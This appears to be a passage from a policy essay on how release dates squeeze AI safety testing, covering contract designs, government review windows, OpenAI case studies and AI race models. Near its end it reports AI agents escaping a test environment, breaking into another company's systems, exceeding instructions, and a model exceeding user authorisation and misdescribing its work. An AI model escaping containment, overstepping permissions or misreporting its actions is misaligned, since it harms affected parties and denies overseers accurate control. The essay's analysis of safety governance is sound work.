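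In a brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before they go on sale. An AI developer could arrange a second review of any model that passes its tests just before a conference or the end of a financial quarter.

Carpenter's own remedy was more money for staff. He thought criticism from investors and patient groups put more pressure on the FDA than the threat of losing fees did. If so, removing the formal penalty wouldn't remove the pressure.

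### A minimum test period

A minimum test period sets how long testing must last before release. It stops a developer from releasing a week earlier by cutting a week of testing.

Balmaceda, Caldentey and Cufré (2025), in *Simple Contracts for Due Diligence and Execution*, examine who should decide how long an expert investigates a project. In their model, the project is either good or bad, and the expert privately gathers noisy evidence about which. Under a fixed-term contract, the principal sets the length of the investigation and pays a flat fee, so the expert has no reason to lie about the result. Under a free-term contract, the expert decides when to stop, and the pay depends on whether the project goes ahead and how it turns out.

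An expert who can choose when to stop can finish as soon as the evidence is clear and keep going when it isn't. But the principal has to pay extra to make the expert investigate long enough, and may even have to let the expert carry out part of the project. In the paper's numerical examples, the fixed term works better when the expert learns slowly or has valuable work elsewhere, and the free term when the expert learns quickly and has less to gain elsewhere.

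In the paper's model, a very short investigation can also be worse than none. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI model is dangerous. Releasing it gains $100 million if it is safe and loses $100 million if it is dangerous, so the developer should hold it back only if testing raises the chance of danger above 50%. Testing costs $500,000 a week. The table applies the paper's formula for noisy evidence, with a learning speed of *σ*² = 0.5 a week and no discounting of future money.

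| Weeks of testing | Dangerous models held back | Safe models held back | Average gain from better decisions | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | $0.25M | $0.5M |
| 2 | 19% | 3% | $1.4M | $1M |
| 4 | 39% | 5% | $4.2M | $2M |
| 8 | 62% | 5% | $8.8M | $4M |

One week of testing rarely produces enough evidence to change the decision, so it isn't worth doing. In the earlier example, the first week was the most valuable because a single dangerous failure was enough to decide the matter. Many safety tests give less decisive results, such as a score slightly higher than expected. If a developer cuts these tests to a few days, the resulting report may be unlikely to stop the release, whatever the tests find.

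Flat pay and a fixed term suit outside safety testers better than pay that depends on a successful launch, which would give them a stake in the release. But Balmaceda and colleagues assume that the expert learns at a steady rate simply by spending the time. A real team could spend four weeks doing very little useful work, a problem that Holmström and Milgrom studied but Balmaceda and colleagues leave out.

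A minimum test period should therefore start only when the testers have the model that will ship and working tools to test it. It should restart if engineers retrain the model in a way that could change the results. The testers should also have work planned for the early weeks, or they may just finish later, as students in a study by Buehler and colleagues did when they had an extra week.

The principal could set the minimum and let the testers extend it. This would keep some of the flexibility of a free-term contract without allowing anyone to stop early, although Balmaceda and colleagues didn't study this arrangement.

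### A release condition

A developer might require the final model to complete 3,000 independent trials with no dangerous failure before it is released, however long the trials take. A lateness penalty would still give the testers a reason to hurry, but they could not save time by running fewer trials.

In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the condition makes part of the thoroughness measurable, but the rest can still decline. Testers could meet the condition with 3,000 easy trials, or engineers could train the model to pass those particular trials. Someone other than the release team should therefore choose the trials and keep some of them secret.

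The rules also need to cover what happens after a failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-trial test by luck. If the developer reruns the test with new trials after each failure, without fixing the model, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 23%. The developer should have to explain what it fixed before each new attempt and report how many attempts it made.

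Conditions that depend on judgement are more vulnerable to time pressure. The FDA already had a release condition, since it may not approve a drug until it is satisfied with the evidence, and Woodcock pointed to this in the agency's defence. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the reviewers still became easier to satisfy as the deadline approached. An AI developer that must show its safeguards are "adequate" could have the same problem. It should write down what counts as adequate before anyone knows whether the model is late.

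An overconfident developer may agree to a strict condition because it expects to pass easily. Its commitment is tested when the model fails close to the release date. If the executives who agreed to the condition can then rewrite it, the condition offers little protection, so changing it should require approval from outside the release team.

### Sign-off by someone with no stake in the date

Holmström and Milgrom also considered how to divide work between employees. If one task is easy to measure and another isn't, an employer can assign them to different people and pay the first for results without drawing the second away from careful work. An AI developer could make one team responsible for the release date and another for deciding whether the tests are good enough.

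The second team is independent only if its members have nothing to gain from an early release. An employee with company shares may gain from one, and so may a manager whose next promotion depends on the head of product. The chief executive has an interest in the release date, yet at Anthropic the chief executive is one of the two people who decide whether a Risk Report is adequate.

An outside auditor has a different conflict of interest, since it may want the developer to hire it again. A fixed fee for a fixed term would reduce this conflict, especially if the board or a government chose the auditor.

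The White House Accord of September 2026 includes some of this separation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. The committee reviews the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. This is valuable, but a committee that examines compliance after the fact can't stop a release date from cutting a test short. To do that, it would have to approve each major release in advance.

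The Accord's dates are also mostly for setting up these bodies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should first meet by the same date. A company could meet every date and still give its auditors too little time with a new model.

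A reviewer with no stake in the date may also be too cautious. Someone who is blamed for accidents but never for delays has a strong incentive to ask for another test. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA was too slow to approve good drugs, which is why Congress set deadlines.

One way to limit this is to make the reviewer say what evidence is missing and how long it would take to get. The executives could appeal to the board, which would have to record its reasons if it overruled the reviewer. The reviewer could have a target date too, as long as missing it didn't count as approval.

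### Moving the release date when training runs late

Delays before testing begins often reduce the time left for it. A developer can prevent this by setting the release date based on when testers receive the final model. If they receive it on day *F* and need *m* days, the model can't come out before day *F* + *m*, even if the developer had planned an earlier date.

Suppose a developer has planned four weeks of testing, and training is equally likely to finish on time or one, two or three weeks late. The table uses the earlier example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials.

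| Training delay | Chance of missing the failure if the release date is fixed | Chance if the release date moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 1 week | 5% | 2% |
| 2 weeks | 14% | 2% |
| 3 weeks | 37% | 2% |
| Average | 14% | 2% |

With a fixed release date, the testers get 2.5 weeks on average. If they always had exactly 2.5 weeks, they would miss the failure only 8% of the time. Their average miss rate is higher than that because the shortest test raises it more than the longer ones lower it. A principal that checks only a developer's average testing time could overlook this.

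The rule delays the release by a week and a half on average. The people who can prevent that delay should bear some of its consequences. Basing the developer's lateness penalty on when the training team hands over a finished model gives that team a reason to be punctual and lets the testers keep their four weeks. A penalty based on the release date would give everyone a reason to rush the testers. The training team might respond by handing over an unfinished model, so the testers should be able to refuse one that doesn't meet agreed standards.

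The same rule should apply to late changes. A small repair might need only a few days of repeated tests, while a new round of training might need the full period. The testers should decide how much testing a change needs, because the engineers who made it have an interest in calling it small.

A moving date may inconvenience customers. The developer can reduce this by announcing a range of dates, or by waiting until the tests are nearly finished before announcing a date.

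### Thirty days of government access

The US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary access period of up to 30 days, in which government testers can examine a model before other organisations receive it. The Director of the NSA decides which models are "covered", based on a secret assessment of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The length was a political compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted only 14. The difference could matter a great deal for rare failures. The table assumes 1,000 independent trials a week.

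| Length of access | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14% | 82% |
| 30 days | 1.4% | 65% |
| 90 days | Less than 0.001% | 28% |

The number of days for testing matters less for automated tests than for work by skilled people, because government testers with more computers could run more automated trials in the same time. Skilled people need time to learn how a new model behaves and find ways to make it attack a realistic target.

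The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, and the maximum will probably become fixed in practice. Once developers have built 30 days into their release plans, as Skadden suggests they consider doing, taking any longer will look like a delay caused by the government. Evidence from drug reviews suggests that reviewers would then bunch their decisions into the last few days, when they have the least time to follow up a worrying result.

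The window could instead become a minimum, if officials came to expect the full 30 days for every model. Outsiders can't tell which is happening, because the government still hadn't published its testing framework when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". But CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part.

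The government has also gone beyond a short voluntary review. In June 2026 it restricted Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on use by foreigners, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the administration had revoked public access. The same commentary reported that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. The order says its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. But a developer may find it hard to refuse a government request to limit access, so 30 days isn't a reliable upper limit on a delay either.

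Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the GPT-5.6 case exposed gaps in the rules. The order doesn't specify when the clock starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when time runs out. The article recommends a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model by default. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill has a similar rule.

Allowing release by default after a missed review deadline protects developers from an endless review and gives the government a reason to finish. But a shortage of government testers could then lead to the release of a dangerous model. In drug review, by contrast, if the FDA misses its deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. That is safer when the main worry is a bad product, but it gives the reviewer less reason to be quick.

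A compromise would be to guarantee the testers a minimum period and allow one extension if they give a specific reason in writing. After that, the developer could go ahead only if it had met its own release conditions. The clock should start when the testers have a working copy of the final model and stop if the developer changes it. Otherwise, a developer could use up most of the 30 days by handing over a model that doesn't run properly.

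## Recognising when a release date is squeezing safety tests

A release date squeezes safety tests when it leads a developer to test less than it would have with more time. Outsiders rarely see the test plan, so they usually learn of a squeeze from employees or lawsuits. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, perhaps partly because its former staff have talked so openly. That doesn't show that other developers test for longer.

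### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. The launch was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its rules for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe such as a biological attack. One anonymous source told the Washington Post, "We basically failed at the process." According to the Post's investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the May date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

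A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had started dry runs a few weeks before the launch. It had also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they could begin as soon as the final model arrived.

In April the team had agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A fallback like this makes it much cheaper to act on bad results. Suppose a failed test would delay a launch by three weeks and each week would cost $20 million. If an earlier version could earn 90% as much in those weeks, the failure would cost $6 million instead of $60 million.

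But the fallback could help only if someone had time to recognise a bad result. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

Some testing took place before the final week. In a statement eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o's risks, and that it had used weaknesses in earlier versions to build tests for later ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that OpenAI had also put off the voice feature until the autumn because of continuing safety tests. A developer that can separate the riskier parts of a product can postpone them and launch the rest on time.

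OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. In a statement, the company also promised more time for safety testing before major launches, but didn't say how much.

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o, its public report on the safety tests, on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. In it, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action, and as medium for persuasion. OpenAI's framework allowed the release of a model rated medium. The report could still help people who used GPT-4o later, but outsiders could not use it to question the launch beforehand.

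A member of OpenAI's own team admitted that GPT-4o's release date compressed its safety tests, which is good evidence that it did. GPT-4o is not known to have caused a catastrophic harm of the kind those tests were meant to detect. Many employees had expected the model to pass, and were dismayed mainly by how the company treated its new procedure.

OpenAI may also have rushed launches before GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before GPT-4o came out, so he was presumably describing earlier products.

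### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their lawsuit's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, learned that Google would unveil a new model on 14 May 2024, and moved GPT-4o's launch forward from later in the year to the day before. They also allege that this compressed months of planned evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

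The Post's article supports the claims about the one-week tests, the party and the employees' complaints, but it doesn't mention Google's event or an order from Altman. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that Florida's lawsuit makes the same two allegations, but a second plaintiff repeating them isn't independent evidence.

Even if the allegations about the date are true, the link to Raine's death is uncertain. The week of tests the Post described covered catastrophic risks, while the lawsuit concerns how ChatGPT treated a vulnerable user over several months. Another month of testing the model's knowledge of biological weapons would not have revealed how it would treat such a user.

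The complaint suggests a more direct link, alleging that the rush also cut short work on OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook for how its models should behave. Under those rules, ChatGPT was allegedly supposed to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume that users had good intentions and not ask them to clarify. With more time, testers might have found such a contradiction, especially if they had simulated long conversations with someone in distress. But GPT-4o had been available for 11 months when Raine died. OpenAI could have changed the rules in that time, so its failure to fix the problem may matter more than the launch date.

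OpenAI denies causing Raine's death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reported that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. The courts still have to settle basic legal questions, including whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a service, claims about defective products may fail whatever the evidence on testing.

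Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main charge is that it made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. A family also sued that month over a death involving GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from its consumer app in February. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* called the allegations in that case "unproven and contested". As of October 2026, no court had found that rushed testing caused a death in any of these cases.

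The lawsuits may still produce better evidence. If OpenAI has to hand over its test plans and internal messages, they could show how much testing its staff had planned before the leaders set the May date. That would help settle the factual dispute even if OpenAI wins on the law.

### Reports of shorter tests in 2025

*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called this "reckless". Some researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

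City AM attributes the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, but doesn't say who set the dates or name a launch that drove them. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, and pointed to automated tools and tests of "near final" models. Neither City AM nor OpenAI links any harm to the shorter tests.

Testers given one week instead of six months would have to work about 26 times as fast to do the same testing, which only automated tests could do. GPT-4's six months may also be a poor standard, since OpenAI probably had to invent many of its methods while testing the model. A better standard would be the testers' own estimate of how long they need for each new model, made before they learn the release date.

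Eleven months after OpenAI promised more time for testing, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting no more time than the preparedness team had with GPT-4o. OpenAI never said how much time it would add, or compared with what, so it is hard to say whether it broke its promise. If it had promised at least three weeks with the final model, any tester could have said whether it kept its word.

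### Money tied to a date

OpenAI has also accepted at least one deadline tied to a large investment. According to the Florida Attorney General's complaint of June 2026, the Japanese investment company SoftBank put $40 billion into OpenAI, and half of this depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. OpenAI completed the necessary restructuring in October 2025. The complaint gives a plaintiff's summary of the deal, and the contract may have contained exceptions or let SoftBank waive the condition.

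As described, the condition was a fixed deadline. Both sides could easily check whether OpenAI had met it, because a company either has a profit cap or doesn't.

The complaint doesn't connect this condition to any decision to release a model. The condition can't explain the haste over GPT-4o, because SoftBank agreed to the investment in 2025, after that launch. An indirect effect is possible, since executives who need to keep investors interested may want to show them impressive new models, but the complaint gives no evidence of this.

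A stock-market listing could create similar pressure. In June 2026, Fox Business described OpenAI as moving towards one, at an estimated value of more than $850 billion. Suppose an investor promised a company $10 billion if it listed its shares by December. Even if the contract didn't mention AI models, the executives might hurry to release one in the autumn to attract buyers for the shares. They might also become more cautious, because a serious accident in November could ruin the listing. Fox Business doesn't report any such condition or connect the listing to a release.

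The penalties for breaking OpenAI's safety promises have been much weaker. In 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of its computing power over four years to controlling AI that is smarter than people. Florida alleges that the team responsible got only 1% to 2%.

| Commitment | What OpenAI risked by missing it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the profit cap by early 2026 | Up to $20 billion of investment | Done by October 2025 |
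| Devote 20% of computing power to controlling advanced AI | Its reputation | 1–2%, according to Florida |
| Allow more time for tests before major launches | Its reputation | Days for some testers in April 2025, according to the Financial Times |

This contrast fits the idea that money matters more to a developer than reputation, but three cases can't prove it. OpenAI may have wanted to lift the cap anyway, and the accounts of the two safety promises come from a plaintiff and from newspaper sources.

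Lawsuits can also give developers a financial reason to test for safety, but unlike a lateness penalty, their cost is uncertain and can come years later. Florida sued more than two years after GPT-4o's launch. Suppose a developer can avoid a three-week delay that would cost $60 million by cutting its tests, and that this creates a 5% chance of a $500 million court award three years later. The expected cost of the award is $25 million. If the developer discounts future costs by 15% a year, that is about $16 million today, so cutting the tests still looks cheaper than the delay. An overconfident developer that puts the chance at 1% would value the cost at only about $3 million.

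The states' main charge would punish a company for unfounded claims about safety. A company could reduce that risk by testing better, but unfortunately it could also do so by saying less about its tests.

### When the date gave way

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and there were problems with how it described its work to them. It gave up less easily on difficult tasks than earlier models did, but Jain said there was a trade-off between "avoiding laziness" in this way and respecting users' limits.

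GPT-6.1 Astra was probably easier to delay partly because its faults would have annoyed customers. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and gives a poor account of what it has done. If a model's only fault were that it could help a few criminals, most customers would never notice, and executives would have less commercial reason to hold it back.

OpenAI also had earlier models to sell, so its executives could delay the new model without leaving customers with nothing. Similarly, the fallback plan for GPT-4o would have let them keep the May date with an older version.

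Recent incidents had also made haste look more dangerous. During the summer, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Associated Press (2026) reported that, the week before the delay, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites. Other AI executives were calling for slower development, which may have eased OpenAI's fear of falling behind.

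OpenAI set no date for resuming training and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This avoids rushing the safeguards to meet a deadline, although the company itself decides when it is confident enough.

The announcement may have had some publicity value, since it came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But giving up a planned release is a real loss, and the delay shows that OpenAI can move a date when a model falls short. Outsiders can't tell how often it does so, because they don't hear about models that barely passed.

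### Observable signs

The cases suggest four signs that an auditor, journalist or board member could look for. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the table also lists records that would help tell the difference.

| Sign | Case | Possible innocent explanation | Useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes the launch before tests start | GPT-4o's launch party | It has a tested version to fall back on | A list, written before testing, of results that would stop the launch |
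| Testers examine a different version from the one released | OpenAI's "near final" tests in 2025 | The last changes were minor, and testers repeated the key tests | A log of which version each test used |
| The safety report arrives after the release | GPT-4o's system card | The tests finished on time, and only the writing was late | The date on which each test finished |
| The developer skips or shortens a step | The limited time for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to review GPT-4o | A simple result needed little review | The reason for the change, and who approved it |

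The version log can greatly change a reader's estimate of the chance that testers missed a failure. Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials on a near-final model and 500 on the released one, and the last round of training introduces a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses. Only the 500 trials on the released model can catch it, so the testers have a 61% chance of missing it. A reader who knew only that they had run 3,500 trials would put the chance at 3%.

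Testing early versions is still good practice, because it helps testers to design better tests for the final model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Some signs of a squeeze are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the release date squeezes safety tests in one release in five, and that the final tests last a week or less in 80% of those releases and 40% of the rest. Out of 100 releases, 16 squeezed ones and 32 others would have short tests, so a release with a short test would have only a one-in-three chance of having been squeezed.

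Suppose an outsider also learns that testers asked for more time and executives refused. If this happens in half of the squeezed releases with short tests but only 5% of the others, 8 squeezed releases and 1.6 others remain, so the chance of a squeeze is 83%. The allegation that Altman overruled his staff therefore matters a lot to the GPT-4o lawsuits because, if true, it is much better evidence of a squeeze than the length of the tests.

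Outsiders shouldn't treat every sign as separate evidence, because a single tight date can lead to a short test, a hurried review and a late report. An observer may learn little more from seeing all three than from seeing one.

### Why a short test can be adequate

A team can finish an evaluation quickly by preparing well and using more people. If the work would take one person 200 days, 40 people can do it in five, provided they can work separately. OpenAI tried to do this with dry runs and evaluators in several cities.

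Extra people help much less once the tests find a problem, so a short test period works best for a model that passes the first time. Suppose engineers need four days to fix a fault, and testers need three days to check the new version. One week then allows one attempt at a repair, and if it fails, the developer has to delay the launch or release a model it knows is faulty. Four weeks would allow four attempts.

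How much time testing needs also depends on how close the model is to a dangerous level. Suppose a developer treats a score of 60% on a test of biological knowledge as dangerous. If a slightly earlier version scored 20%, a few days of testing may be enough to confirm that the final model is still well below the limit. If the earlier version scored 55%, the testers should try harder to draw out what the final model can do, and a week is unlikely to be enough.

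A release can also be safe after poor tests if the model has no serious fault for better tests to find. To show that squeezing the tests made a release unsafe, a critic would need evidence that the model had a dangerous fault, that the missing tests would probably have caught it, and that the developer would have acted on the result. In GPT-4o's case, OpenAI had at least agreed in advance to launch an older version if the tests turned up anything alarming.

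## Accounting for competing developers

A developer that delays a release for testing loses sales and may fall behind its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing for one market. In the model, each month of head start improves a developer's odds against any one rival by about 8%. Suppose the market is worth $100 billion to the winner and none of the three has a head start. If only one developer delays by a month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which costs it about $1.6 billion on average. If all three delay by a month, their chances stay the same.

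A $60 million lateness penalty is tiny by comparison. A minimum test period that would be too damaging for one developer to keep alone may do it little harm if its rivals keep it too.

### Why more rivals can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

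As more firms enter, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the winner should expect to lose more than it gains from building AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that firms do this because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part in the race.

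Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm gains $100 billion if it builds AGI safely and loses $100 billion in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. At a 60% chance of catastrophe, the firm loses an average of $20 billion if it wins the race and $60 billion if a rival does. So it races, although it would rather nobody built AGI.

Limits on resources, such as a cap on computing power, always delay AGI in this model, but they can also make it more dangerous. Suppose a firm has 100 units of computing power and spends 60 on speed and 40 on safety. Under a cap of 80, it might spend 55 on speed and 25 on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cap raises the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and lowers it when there are more. A regulator would need to know which case applies, and can't tell from seeing firms race, because they race in both.

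Gan's model shows how much of the haste comes from competition. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the hazard, a measure of the accumulated risk of catastrophe, by at least

$$N r + \kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi$$

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early helps a developer win the market, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than *r* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals. With three developers and Gan's other values, the threshold is 0.083. If the three decided together, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025.

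More rivals do not increase danger in every model. Polborn (2025), one of the three researchers, earlier described a race in *Competitively irresponsible* in which extra players reduce recklessness, and only the most reckless player determines how far the others can go. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that rivalry can lead a firm to release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or to wait too long because it can learn from a rival's experience for free. Premature release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

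### Penalties, rewards and voluntary pledges

The Anh Han and colleagues use evolutionary models, in which players copy strategies that have worked well for others instead of calculating the best one. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players need a certain number of rounds to finish a technology. A player that works safely gives up some of its payoff and moves at normal speed. A player that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. In the base model, the setback hurts only that player, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues a catastrophe hurts everyone. A player has more reason to be careful when it bears the whole loss itself.

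The results depend on how long the race lasts. In a short race, players who ignore safety tend to win, which sometimes harms society. But regulation improves the outcome only under some conditions, because a risky technology may be worth developing quickly if its benefits are large and accidents are rare.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han et al., 2021) finds that penalties can slow unsafe players but can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited society. Rewarding safe players avoids this problem in several of the paper's scenarios because it helps them move faster.

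Their *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022) lets players choose whether to sign a pledge to work safely. Other players or an institution punish only those who sign and then break it. This produced good outcomes in all the short races they studied. A player with a good reason to take risks could decline to sign.

The penalty matters when a developer would gain by breaking its pledge even if everyone else kept theirs. To deter the breach, the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery has to be at least as large as the gain. If breaking a pledge earns a developer $200 million and the chance of discovery is 50%, the penalty has to be at least $400 million. If the developer overestimates its ability to hide the breach and puts the chance at 20%, the penalty has to be at least $1 billion.

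A developer that prefers to keep its pledge as long as its rivals keep theirs needs to be able to see what they are doing, but it doesn't need a penalty.

### An experiment with a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race of this kind on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

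In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe from the second round on. Its last two columns are calculated from the rules for a nine-round race, the expected length.

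| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Average points each if both always choose Safe | Average points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting data, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people didn't. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

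The payoffs may explain the first result. If two players always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the race and earns about 99 points on average, even when the maximum risk is 90%, because one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A higher maximum risk greatly lowers the expected payoff from repeated Unsafe choices but barely reduces the incentive to make a single one.

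Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. Once the researchers allowed for such differences, the three groups no longer differed significantly.

### What players did when they fell behind

The paper's title refers to a finding from an unplanned test. After both players chose Safe in a round, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. On the larger of two estimates, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. That estimate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113).

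The estimated pattern reverses among players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those in the lead somewhat more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that treats all situations alike shows no clear link between a player's position and their choices.

The rules may also explain some of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without risk and earn 1.4 points more per round. Such a player might be choosing sensibly rather than out of fear of falling behind. A real developer in second place, however, can cause a serious accident and suffer the consequences.

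The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. If a player had just chosen Safe and had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe would raise that chance to about 65%. But in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and no longer clearly significant.

The researchers also compared simple strategies in an evolutionary model. Always choosing Unsafe did best at 10%, while starting with Safe and then copying the opponent did best at 90%. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, the copier finishes half a step behind and loses the prize but keeps 16.6 points. A player who also chose Unsafe every time would average 6.8.

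An experiment like this can show that people take risks against a rival even when they know the exact odds. It can also disprove a simple prediction, such as that raising the maximum penalty will make people more careful. It can't show how much competition contributes to this risk-taking, because every player had a rival. It also doesn't test overconfidence, because the screen told each player their current risk.

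Firms also differ from individuals playing for £2 because they have boards, lawyers, customers and months to decide, all of which might make them more careful. Their employees may also compete for promotion, and their accidents can hurt outsiders, whereas the experiment included only private risk. The falling-behind effect is still a reasonable hypothesis about AI developers, partly because a team that is late for a fixed deadline has a similar reason to gamble.

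### The most optimistic developer releases first

Competition can make developers look overconfident even if none of them is biased. Suppose five developers with similar models each estimate their model's safety margin, meaning how far the model is above the minimum safe level. The true margin is the same for all five, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

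Each developer's estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five estimates exceeds the truth by 1.16 on average. If the developer with the highest estimate releases first, the first model on the market will usually be less safe than its developer thought. An observer who looks only at first releases may conclude that developers are overconfident, when the first to release is just the one who happened to overestimate most.

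The effect grows with the number of developers. In the last column of the table, the true margin is −1, so the model is unsafe. A developer releases it if its own estimate of the margin is above zero.

| Developers | Average error of the highest estimate | Chance that at least one releases the unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

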